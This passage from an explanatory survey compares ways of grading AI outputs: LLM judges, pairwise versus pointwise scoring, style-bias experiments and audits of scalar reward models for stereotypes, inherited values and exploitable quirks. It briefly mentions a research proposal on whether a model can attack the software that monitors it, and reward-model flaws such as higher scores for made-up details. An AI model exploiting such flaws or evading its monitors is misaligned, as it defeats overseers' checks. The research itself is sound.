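| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 48.8% |

GPT-4o did best when it compared two responses without giving reasons. The three small judges did best when they scored each response alone, also without reasons. When they compared two responses, leaving out the reasons lowered their accuracy by 5 to 21 points. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that direct comparison requires a stronger model, and that written reasoning partly compensates for a weaker one.

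Writing reasons before a score can hurt scoring because it narrows the distribution of possible scores. Without reasons, a judge's probability may be split between 6 and 8. Once it has written that the response contains a minor error, nearly all the probability may fall on 7. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation of the possible scores was about 0.8 points without reasons and 0.3 with them. *RRC* found the same problem, with its model's label probabilities near 1 after reasoning. Averaging over the possible scores helps less when the distribution is narrow. Across the four judges, removing the reasons improved pointwise scoring by 6.5 points with averaging but by only 1.4 points with the most likely score.

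These judges date from 2024 or earlier and wrote only short explanations, so the results may not hold for newer models trained to reason at length. The experiment also used just one explanation per verdict. Several explanations might cover different faults, and averaging over them could restore some of the lost detail.

### Combining several critiques

In outline, DeepSeek's generative judge first writes principles, which are criteria suited to the prompt, then a critique of the responses, and then a mark from 1 to 10 for each. Liu and colleagues trained it with a reward of +1 if the best response got the highest mark and −1 if it didn't. When they use several runs, they shuffle the responses before each one and add up each response's marks. If one response gets 7, 8 and 6 over three runs and another gets 7, 6 and 7, the first wins by 21 to 20.

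Some critiques are bad, so the team also trained a filter, which they call a meta reward model, to estimate whether a critique's verdict is correct. The system adds up marks only from the half of the critiques with the highest estimates. The filter is itself a scalar reward model, applied to critiques instead of answers.

Liu and colleagues built all the graders in the next table on Gemma-2-27B and trained them on the same data as far as each design allowed. RMB is another general preference benchmark. The overall figure also includes PPE Preference, the part of PPE based on human preferences.

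| Grader | RewardBench | PPE Correctness | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley-Terry | 81.7 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Pairwise, number only | 87.1 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| CLoud, a critique and then a computed number | 82.0 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek's judge, one critique | 86.0 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek's judge, 32 critiques | 88.5 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek's judge, 32 critiques and filter | 90.4 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

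With one critique, the generative judge beat the scalar model by only 1.3 points on average. It was 11 points better on RMB but 7 points worse on PPE Correctness, where one might expect reasoning to help most. Using 32 critiques with the filter took many times the compute and still didn't close the gap on PPE Correctness.

The gain from voting depends on how the single critique used as the baseline was generated. In the table, the judge wrote that critique by always choosing the most likely token. A single randomly sampled critique scored 67.9, below the scalar model's score. Eight sampled critiques raised this to 70.6, and another 24 added 0.4 points, less than the filter then added.

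The content of the reasoning also matters. Without the step that writes principles, the judge's score with one critique fell from 69.9 to 67.5. In a preliminary test on difficult chat, GPT-4o was 75.9 percent accurate with principles it had written itself and 76.1 percent accurate without any. Its accuracy rose to 77.8 percent with principles the team had selected because they led to correct verdicts. Selecting principles this way requires already knowing the right answers, so the team trained the judge to write better principles for new prompts.

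CLoud gained only 0.3 points from eight runs. Its critiques varied a lot between runs but the scores it gave hardly did, so the content of the critiques seems to have had little effect on the output layer.

### Reasoning first, then a scalar score

Lee and colleagues tried to fix that weakness with LatentRM, which trains the reasoning to be useful to the output layer. One copy of a language model reads all the responses to a prompt, writes a rubric, evaluates each response and scores it from 0.0 to 10.0. A second copy, with a scalar output layer, reads the prompt, the responses and all of this text. It computes its own number for each response from the hidden state just before the written score. The system ranks the responses by these numbers, not the written scores.

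During training, the second copy learns to give the correct ranking a high probability, using the Bradley-Terry formula extended to more than two responses. The first copy's reward is the logarithm of that probability, so it learns to write reasoning that helps the second copy rank well, even if the first copy's own written scores are wrong.

The comparison graders used the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the same training data of about 43,000 prompts. One of them, MultitaskRM, has the same two copies as LatentRM but rewards the first copy for ordering its written scores correctly. The first column of figures shows rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relationship.

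| Grader | Rank correlation on held-out data | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.673 | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Generative, before training | 0.497 | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Generative, after training | 0.588 | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| MultitaskRM | 0.706 | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8% | 72.1% |

The scalar model ranked responses better than the generative judge on data similar to the training data. On RM-Bench, the generative judge was clearly better, mainly on the pairs where style is most misleading. It got 75.9 percent of those right, compared with 61.6 percent for the scalar model, while the two were level on the easy pairs. The PPE Correctness average again combines opposite results. The generative judge led by 86 to 76 percent on math, but the scalar model led by 60 to 50 percent on code and 64 to 52 percent on instruction following.

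MultitaskRM and the trained generative judge both read all the responses, write reasons and learn from the same reward for their written scores. The main difference is that MultitaskRM takes its final scores from the scalar layer. This raised accuracy on PPE Correctness by 8 points but made almost no difference on RM-Bench. Like the results on averaging, the gain suggests that a judge's network often contains more information about the ranking than its written score does. But MultitaskRM also uses a second copy of the network, so some of the gain may come from the extra capacity.

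Lee and colleagues attribute LatentRM's success to training both parts for the same goal, but LatentRM beat MultitaskRM by only 0.2 points on PPE Correctness and 1.1 on RM-Bench. They ran each experiment once, so differences this small could be due to chance. The large improvement over the plain scalar model is more convincing, but LatentRM differs from that model in two ways. It reads all the responses instead of one, and it also reads the reasoning. Testing a scalar model that read all the responses without any reasoning would have separated the two effects.

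When a model reads the other responses to score each one, a developer who adds a response later may have to score the whole set again. LatentRM also samples its reasoning, so its scores are not reproducible in the way a plain scalar model's are.

### Choosing between research proposals

The accuracy figures so far mostly concern chat, math and code. On some judgements, strong generative judges do little better than chance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models, given two proposals for AI safety research, can pick the one that experienced researchers prefer. One proposal was to measure whether observing details such as response delays helps a model attack the software that monitors it.

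Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least 2 points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher about which proposal was better 77 percent of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent.

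The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60 percent of pairs at maximum reasoning effort. The others ranged down to about 41 percent, all within the range that guessing could produce. Fable 5's result is only narrowly outside that range, and with 19 models compared, one could easily score that high by luck.

More reasoning may still have helped Fable 5. When it saw both proposals together, it scored 48 percent at low effort and judged about 11 more pairs correctly at maximum effort. When it rated one proposal at a time, its accuracy rose from 46 to 58 percent. No other model improved in both formats. Seeing the proposals together made little difference, at least for Fable 5.

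The judges' written justifications pointed to one source of error. The researchers and the models received the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question behind it. Yet when both proposals answered the same question, that consideration appeared to drive 42 percent of the models' justifications. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Scores alone would not have suggested this experiment. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69 percent accuracy, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right.

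A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. More time could change the labels as well as the models' answers. But even with that time limit, the researchers agreed with each other far more often than the models agreed with them.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the leaders on general benchmarks for AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the results can't reliably rank the models.

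*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports similar results for research decisions on a similar benchmark. In it, 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, had to choose how an AI agent should proceed at a decision point in a long task. They averaged 51 percent on both types of research question. On engineering questions, they averaged 58 percent on one type but only 36 percent on the other, which required them to recognize a mistake the agent had not yet noticed.

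## Experiments that add an irrelevant feature to a response

A grader can pick the right response for a bad reason, such as its length or confident tone, and accuracy doesn't measure this. Researchers can test for it by changing only a feature that shouldn't matter and checking whether the verdict changes.

### Assertive, wordy and flattering rewrites

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used this approach to compare pointwise and pairwise judging. They had a language model rewrite responses in one of three styles: confident and authoritative, wordy and academic, or extremely polite and supportive. The model had to keep all facts and figures and leave any errors uncorrected.

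The judges were four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, two with 3 billion parameters, one with 70 billion and one with 72 billion. In the pairwise version, a judge chose between A, B and a tie, and the team combined its probabilities from both orders of the responses to cancel position bias. In the pointwise version, the judge rated each response from 1 to 7. The team took verdicts from the probabilities the judge assigned to the possible answers, and left for future work how writing an explanation first would affect them.

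The first experiment used MT-Bench answers from six chatbots. The team recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, rewrote the losing answer in one of the three styles, and had the judge evaluate the pair again. The rewritten answer won about 35 percent of the time in pairwise judging, but only 9 percent of the time when the judge scored each answer separately. The three styles were almost equally effective, and the large judges were no more resistant than the small ones.

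The second experiment used 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions. One prompt asked how to pay taxes and required exactly three paragraphs, certain keywords and a bulleted list. The judges had to consider only the formatting, which a program can check. Both the original response and the rewrite followed all three instructions, so the correct verdict was a tie.

| Judge | Verdicts that flipped, pairwise | Verdicts that flipped, pointwise | Ties on matched responses, pairwise | Ties on matched responses, pointwise |
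|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

The flip rates have no baseline from neutral rewrites. Some of the six chatbots, such as LLaMA-13B, wrote poor answers, and the rewriting model may have made them clearer as well as more assertive, so some flips could be reasonable. Clearer answers don't explain why pairwise verdicts flipped so much more often, since both protocols used the same rewrites.

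In a third experiment, the quality of the responses also varied. One response followed all three formatting instructions, while the other broke one, two or three of them. Both protocols usually identified the better response when neither response had an added style. The team then made only the worse response more assertive. Pairwise accuracy fell sharply for the two large judges, especially when the assertive response broke only one or two instructions. Pointwise accuracy hardly changed.

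### Robust scores or a coarse scale?

A judge can produce frequent ties without judging well. If it gave every response a 5, every pair would tie and it would never favour an assertive tone. A seven-point scale can also hide a bias. Suppose a judge's underlying estimates are spread evenly between whole numbers, and an assertive tone adds 0.1 points. After rounding, the score changes for only 10 percent of responses, so 90 percent of pairs tie, which is close to the tie rates in the table. A side-by-side comparison could detect the same 0.1-point difference in every pair.

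Unrounded scores would help settle this. Tripathi and colleagues describe averaging the seven ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Such averages would almost never tie, so the reported ties probably come from rounded scores or from the most likely rating. The change in the unrounded averages would show how much the judges favored an assertive tone when scoring one response at a time.

The third experiment is harder to explain by rounding, because tone counted for more relative to formatting when the judges saw both responses. If comparison simply magnified every difference, it would magnify the broken instruction along with the tone, and the better response should still win. One possible reason is that checking three instructions in two texts at once is difficult, and a judge that misses the violation chooses by tone instead. If so, a judge that writes out its check of each instruction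 might do much better. These judges are also from 2024, and the study includes no GPT or Claude judges.

Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot could climb a leaderboard by sounding more assertive. They ranked the six chatbots, made the answers of the three lowest more assertive, and ranked all six again. In the pairwise ranking, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose considerably. The pointwise ranking changed less, but it was wrong from the start, with GPT-4, the strongest of the six, in the bottom three.

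An irrelevant third response can affect a comparison too. When Llama 3 judges ranked three responses, replacing the third with a different one reversed the order of the other two in 7 to 17 percent of cases. Some of these reversals may be noise, since the figures aren't compared with how often the order reverses when the same three responses are ranked again. The same could happen with graders that give each response its own score but read all the responses first, such as DeepSeek's judge.

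All of these experiments used language models that choose a letter or a rating, so they compare pointwise with pairwise judging and don't test scalar reward models. Scalar scores are much finer, so a bonus for tone that is too small to change a rating on a seven-point scale could still decide a best-of-n selection between two candidates with nearly equal scores.

### Small differences that matter

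*Who can we trust?* (2026) summarizes a common view that pairwise comparisons are more stable and closer to human judgement than absolute scores. Some recent results support the claim about accuracy. In Landesberg's experiment with GPT-5, 3,662 pairs had tied scores even though the reference labels favoured one response. When GPT-5 compared these responses directly, it named a winner 97.9 percent of the time, with 78.5 percent accuracy, so it could recognize differences in most of these pairs that the scores did not show.

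*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports a similar result for judges that assessed descriptions of a simulated lander. Both judges, Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite, were more accurate when they compared descriptions than when they scored them. Flash ranked the descriptions more accurately than Flash-Lite but scored them less accurately, because it often used the ends of the scale. It gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, so half of the pairs tied, compared with 2.7 percent when it ranked them.

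These results are compatible with those of Tripathi and colleagues. Comparing responses side by side makes a judge more sensitive to small differences, whether in quality or only in style. This helps when choosing between several good drafts. When checking whether a response follows explicit rules, most small differences are irrelevant, so scoring each response separately may be safer.

### Testing whether confidence falls

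Zang and colleagues used Reward Auditor to examine 26 graders, most of them scalar reward models. The method measures confidence as well as verdicts, because changing the text can greatly reduce a model's confidence in the better response without changing its verdict. For each pair of responses, the auditor computes the Bradley-Terry probability that the better one wins, before and after the change, and records the drop. The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops. For example, an average drop of 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.20 gives an effect size of 0.2.

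The auditor then uses a permutation test to check whether the fall could be due to chance. If a change has no systematic effect, a fall of 0.04 should be as common as a rise of 0.04. The auditor flips the sign of each difference at random, repeats this many times, and counts how often the fall is at least as strong as in the real data. The result is significant if this happens in fewer than 5 percent of the repeats. A grader fails the audit only if the effect size also exceeds a margin that the auditor chooses. The framework includes a correction for running many tests at once, because some would otherwise look significant by chance.

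Five of the ten changes affect the user's message, for example by adding typos or a meaningless web link. The other five affect the responses. The table counts significant falls on the chat questions in RM-Bench for six of the changes:

| Change | Scalar reward models, out of 21 | Generative judges, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos in the user's message | 11 | 0 |
| Random web link after the user's message | 12 | 1 |
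| Longer, more detailed responses | 2 | 1 |
| Markdown formatting in the responses | 6 | 2 |
| Synonyms for key words in the responses | 17 | 2 |
| Responses translated into another language | 18 | 3 |

The other two graders are language models trained directly on preferences. One of them, SOLAR, had the largest falls for both length (effect size 0.77) and Markdown (0.91).

Reactions to typos and web links are clearly undesirable, since neither changes what the user wants. Synonyms and translations are less clear-cut, because automatic word replacement can make a good response awkward or slightly wrong, and a grader should notice that. Zang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on surface wording more than meaning, but damage to the text may explain some of the drops.

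The test is also a poor measure of a simple preference for long answers, because its formulas apply the change to both responses in a pair, so a fixed bonus for extra length would cancel out. RM-Bench's own pairs with misleading style are a more direct test, and the generative judge of Lee and colleagues did better on them than their scalar model did.

Three generative judges are too few for a general comparison with scalar models. They also had advantages over the scalar models, since they saw both responses, wrote a short explanation before judging, and were told to ignore style, formatting, language and length. Even so, Markdown significantly lowered the confidence of two judges, and translation lowered that of all three, so telling a judge to ignore a feature evidently doesn't guarantee that it will.

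Size may matter more than the kind of grader. Only four of the 26 graders had no significant fall in any of the ten tests, and three of those four were the largest scalar models, with 27 to 34 billion parameters. Two of these three come from the same developer, though, so shared training data could also explain the result. Passing the audit also doesn't prove that a grader is accurate, because a grader's confidence can't fall much if it is already low.

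The graders were much steadier on math and code than on chat and safety questions. Zang and colleagues also checked whether the audit predicts problems in training. They chose five low-risk and five high-risk graders, and used each to train one policy on clean text and another on altered text. The higher a grader's risk, the worse the policy trained on altered text did against the one trained on clean text, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Picking graders from the two extremes tends to make this correlation stronger than it would be across all 26 graders.

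### When judges prefer AI writing to expert writing

Rewriting a response in a set style isolates one feature, but real texts differ in many ways at once. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested judges on such texts in *Aligning Autoresearch*, a report from Meta. They removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from well-written computer science papers. A model then wrote a replacement of about the same length, and a judge compared it with the original in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol served as both writers and judges.

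The judges preferred the model's version in 63.5 to 84.6 percent of cases, depending on the writer and judge. They were instructed to reason step by step and to consider clarity, precision, substance and fit with the rest of the paper, but written reasoning was not enough to make them favour the expert's text. Extra length can't explain the result, because the writers had to stay within about 15 percent of the original word count. In earlier trials without a limit, models often wrote two or three times as much as the human authors, and this tended to raise the models' scores.

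Li and colleagues assume that the expert's version is better. This is reasonable for carefully selected papers, but they don't report a blind comparison in which other experts chose between the same sections. Some of the model's versions may have been clearer.

A standard rubric made the preference for AI writing stronger. GPT-5.6 produced instructions for writing a separate rubric for each missing section, with four to six weighted criteria. A judge then scored each version separately, rather than comparing the two directly, and gave it 0 to 10 on every criterion. The model's version got the higher total every time. Pointwise scoring can prevent a contrast between two texts from distracting the judge, but it doesn't help if the criteria reward the wrong feature.

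The rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should mention. Models scored well by summarizing the whole paper in each section, while human authors lost points for leaving out details that belonged in other sections. A reader could find this problem in the written criteria.

Li and colleagues then had another model repeatedly revise the instructions for writing rubrics, using examples where the human version had scored too low. The revised instructions penalized material from other sections and treated selective omission as a strength. On five papers held out from this process, the model's version had scored an average of 4.2 points higher than the human's before the revisions, and the human's scored 2.8 points higher after them. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was both the writer and the judge in this experiment.

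Since the revision process aimed to make human texts win, it could have produced criteria that only recognize human writing. Li and colleagues tested this with papers of different writing quality. Human sections beat GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points in well-written papers, 0.95 in average ones and 0.37 in poorly written ones. There is no obvious reason the lead would shrink with writing quality if the criteria only recognized human authorship. Li and colleagues used a language model to rate the papers' writing quality, and human ratings would have made the evidence stronger.

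Even with a good rubric, the judge's capability also matters. Li and colleagues used the same method for fiction, with novels by Nobel and Pulitzer winners as the human texts. With the same rubrics, three judges scored the novelists' passages above Muse Spark's continuations, but the weakest judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scored the continuations 0.55 points higher on average.

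## Audits of scalar reward models, which give no reasons

In Meta's experiments, a reader could see from the written rubric why judges favoured AI writing. A scalar reward model outputs only a score, so an auditor has no written reasons to check. The auditor can instead change one feature of a response and see how the score changes, as Reward Auditor does. Other options are to score a very large number of responses and look at those with the highest and lowest scores, or to examine the numbers inside the network.

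Scalar scores take little compute, so it is practical to test many changes or search for extremes. For example, Google's open model Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and a reward model built from it can score every single-token answer to a question in about 256,000 short passes. A judge that wrote a 300-token critique of each answer would need about 77 million sequential steps, and a pairwise judge would need to compare about 33 billion pairs. Scalar scores also have no sampling noise, so scoring a response once before a change and once after it is enough to show the effect on that response.

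### Changing one feature at a time

An auditor who changes one feature at a time only finds biases that someone thought to test. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had language models suggest what to test. They audited an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, which then led the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. One language model looked at sample responses and their scores and proposed features that might raise the score. Other models rewrote responses with and without each feature, changing as little else as possible. The average difference between the two scores measured how much the feature raised the score. A feature counted as a bias if it raised the score but Claude Sonnet 4.5, comparing the same versions, usually preferred the one without it. The pipeline then tested variations on the most promising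 features.

One search started from a typo in a sample response about politics. Spelling errors lowered the score by 0.40 points on average, and doubled words lowered it by 0.76. Extra spaces between words raised it by 0.91. Triple spaces, which few auditors would have thought to test, raised it by 0.41, although Claude preferred the triple-spaced version only 3 percent of the time.

A more worrying bias is that adding specific false details to an answer raised its score by 2.5 points on average when users asked about plausible events that never happened. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of that size implies a 93 percent chance that the version with false details is preferred, whereas Claude preferred it 16 percent of the time.

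The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate biases, of which 10 held up on new prompts for both the reward model and Claude. It probably missed others, because when Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a reward model, the language model often failed to suggest features that nearly all or almost none of the sample responses had. The rewrites may also have changed more than the intended feature, though the team used three rewriting models to reduce this risk. Measuring the reward model's preferences cost little, but using Claude to check whether they were mistakes was the main expense and limited the study to one family of reward models.

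### Every token as an answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters. All were built from Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 family, and nearly all were in RewardBench's top twenty.

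Even two models from the same developer gave their highest scores to different words. The one built from Gemma scored "love", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder" highest, the last being a recently invented word for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The one built from Llama scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code.

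To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used 1.8 million comparisons from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and ideas from Wikipedia. They had each model score more than 7,000 of these items as candidates for the greatest thing ever. The rank correlation between two models averaged 0.55, meaning they put about 78 percent of pairs in the same order. Between a model and the website's users, it averaged only 0.29, or about 65 percent of pairs. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. A developer who swaps one highly ranked reward model for another may therefore change the values that a policy learns.

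Asking for the worst thing ever did not simply reverse the scores. Many tokens scored badly as answers to both questions, and a few, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. With the positive question, the models separated positive words from each other more sharply than negative ones. With the negative question, they separated negative words more sharply on average, but only five of the ten models showed this reversal. Christian and colleagues suspect that asking annotators for the better response, and never for the worse one, makes reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses. Their guess is reasonable, but testing it would require training models on annotators' answers to both kinds of question.

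The models also tended to give common words higher scores. Word frequency predicted the score in all ten models for "the best thing ever" and in seven for "the worst". Positive words are more common in English, so the team controlled for how positive each word was. The effect remained in only two models for "best" but appeared in eight for "worst". Reward models start out as language models that predict likely text, and they may have kept some preference for likely words.

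The most troubling results concern groups of people. "Black people" ranked around 200th among EloEverything's users but around 6,600th on average among the reward models. The Llama model above scored "homosexuals" lower than almost every other token. A search for the worst-scoring short answers found "Jews" both when the question asked for the greatest thing ever and when it asked for the worst. The model seems to penalize the word itself, since simple hostility towards Jews should have led it to score the word highly as an answer to the negative question. Christian and colleagues suggest that names of groups appear mostly in the rejected responses of safety datasets, so a reward model learns to give low scores to mentions of these groups as well as to insults.

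### What one-word answers cannot show

A low score for "Black people" as the greatest thing ever does not show that the model would mark down a good essay on Black history. The question gives no context in which the term would be natural, and EloEverything's users are not a representative sample of the public. Single-word answers also cannot show how a model weighs accuracy against length, or whether it detects an error in an argument. Most tokens are fragments that no chatbot would give as a complete answer, so their ranks may never affect training.

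Scoring every longer answer is infeasible, since even two Gemma tokens allow 65 billion combinations. Christian and colleagues adapted a search method from research on attacking chatbots. It starts with an arbitrary string, uses the network's gradients to find tokens worth swapping, and keeps swaps that move the score in the desired direction. When the Gemma model scored answers naming the greatest thing ever, "** LIFE." got 9.4, stray formatting marks included, while the best single tokens got about 4.6. Longer searches found ungrammatical strings full of emoji and warm phrases. A policy that optimized the score without restraint might drift towards such strings, but the search isn't guaranteed to find the best or worst answer.

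### Value differences that start in the base model

"Love" and "freedom" were part of a wider pattern. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ten reward models with 54 versions of the question. It used a dictionary from psychology that sorts words into agency (individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, such as "friends" and "love"). When the question was positive, reward models built from Llama ranked agency words higher than those built from Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. When it was negative, both differences reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

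The team found the same split in the language models from which developers had built the reward models, both before and after those models learned to follow instructions. To compare the language models directly, they used the formula for the best policy in RLHF. That formula says how a reward turns a starting model π₀ into a trained policy π, so one can also solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + c(x)

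Here c(x) is a prompt offset. The formula allows any two language models to define a reward. With Gemma as the starting model and Llama as the result, it gives the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama. In practice, the logarithm is enormous for some junk tokens that both models almost never produce. The team therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the token's two probabilities, p from Gemma and q from Llama:

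score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

If Gemma gives a word a 10 percent chance and Llama gives it 50 percent, the score is 0.48. If the chances are one in a trillion and one in a billion, the ratio is far larger but the score is practically zero. In the comparison of the small Gemma and Llama models, "Freedom" had the highest score of all tokens, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

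The best evidence that the base model causes the difference comes from the team's own training runs. They trained one reward model from Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and another from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, using the same preference pairs and settings, and saved a copy of each every 1,000 steps. With about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed.

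In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, but closing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. Even then, a reward model built from Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two. Another developer's Gemma and Llama models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method deliberately preserved the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its values.

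Christian and colleagues relied on one-word answers and trained only small models. They did not test generative judges, which also start from base models and so may well inherit values in the same way.

### Benchmark rank and social bias

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested reward models on whole sentences. One of their datasets, StereoSet, has 2,123 pairs in which one sentence continues a text with a stereotype and the other continues it with the opposite. The table shows how often Skywork's older 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the opposite of the stereotype higher, calculated from their log-odds:

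| Kind of stereotype | Pairs | Opposite of the stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Occupation | 827 | 42% |
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The overall figure looks neutral only because biases in opposite directions cancel out. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the study, 12 clearly scored gender stereotypes higher than their opposites, and none clearly did the reverse.

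Twenty-four models in the study had published RewardBench scores. These scores correlated strongly (0.80) with accuracy on tests of safety, morality and ethics that have correct answers. They had almost no correlation with overall avoidance of stereotypes (0.14) or with the size of gender bias in a test that swaps pronouns (−0.09). But models with higher scores tended to avoid stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52) more often.

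The overall correlation also depends on which models are included. Eleven of the 24 are policies trained directly on preferences. Among the other 13, benchmark score correlated at 0.74 with overall avoidance of stereotypes, but did not reliably predict avoidance of gender or occupational stereotypes. The correlations for race and religion disappeared among models from the same base-model family, which fits the evidence that reward models inherit values from their base models.

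Audits of the same bias can also give different results. ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, was almost perfectly neutral in the pronoun test, but it scored the stereotype higher in about two thirds of StereoSet's gender pairs, the largest share for any model that Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined in depth. An auditor's conclusion can also depend on an arbitrary choice of prompt. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes best among those models, scored an irrelevant sentence above a fitting but stereotypical one in 56 percent of pairs. The share fell to 13 percent when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation of the text.

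### Splitting the score into parts

A developer can build a reward model that outputs more than one score. ArmoRM scores a response on several qualities, using separate output layers called heads, and then combines the scores into a total. With heads for accuracy and conciseness, for example, an auditor could see whether LLaMA's repetitive answer about bond purchases lost points for its content or its wording. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, object that each head is itself a scalar model. A low accuracy score doesn't show which sentence lowered it, or whether the content affected it at all. Training the heads also requires ratings for every quality, which cost more to collect than simple preferences. ArmoRM's contradictory results on gender bias illustrate the limits of this approach, since a head for helpfulness does not reveal a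 preference for stereotypes.

Zhang and colleagues split the score inside the network instead. Each number in a hidden state usually plays a part in many concepts, so reading the numbers one by one tells an auditor little. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the hidden state as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single concept. The team trained one on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama model, discarded the layers above it, and computed the reward directly from the features:

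r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + ... + w_M z_M

Here z is how strongly each feature activates and w is its learned weight. The version built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. The weights come from ordinary preference training and don't require extra ratings. GPT-4o described each feature after reading texts that activated it. A feature described as harmful advice had a negative weight, while one for calculations and programming had a positive weight.

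This design did not reduce accuracy. The model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary Skywork model of similar origin, though the autoencoder is not the only difference between them. Changing the weight of one safety-related feature raised the model's scores for safe responses to safety prompts and hardly affected its other scores.

The feature descriptions are less convincing as explanations. The feature for "ethical considerations" also responds to "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", and the feature for offensive language responds to a mild joke about tourists in a bar. The descriptions may be too narrow, or the features may mix several concepts. Adding up as many as 192 contributions also accounts for the arithmetic exactly, but few people could follow it.

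Other researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to trained reward models. *SAFER* (2025) looks for features that respond differently to the preferred and rejected answers in safety data, then tests those features by using them to corrupt or clean a training set. An earlier LessWrong post, *Interpreting preference models w/ sparse autoencoders*, reports that its method did not find all the features that affected the reward. A commenter found it unclear whether the method beats looking at which responses a model scores highly and guessing why. The author replied that the features could help explain why two responses get different scores. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy had little success with autoencoders in early experiments and got their results by rewriting responses.

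### Explanations from a second model

Another substitute is to have a language model explain the reward model's choices. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to read two responses and describe what made one score higher, such as breaking a solution into ordered steps. To test each description, they had another model add the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and remove it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score.

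GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests 35 to 38 percent of the time, depending on the reward model. Training the explainers on which descriptions had passed raised this to between 38 and 48 percent. Even after training, more than half of these plausible explanations failed at least one test. Some failures may be due to clumsy edits rather than the explanation.

The explanations that passed were still useful. For one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, they pointed to six suspicious habits, including padding, polished wording and precise but empty statements of confidence. He and colleagues added such habits to rejected responses in human preference data and trained the reward model further, so that it would learn not to reward them. They also trained a copy on the same amount of ordinary preference data:

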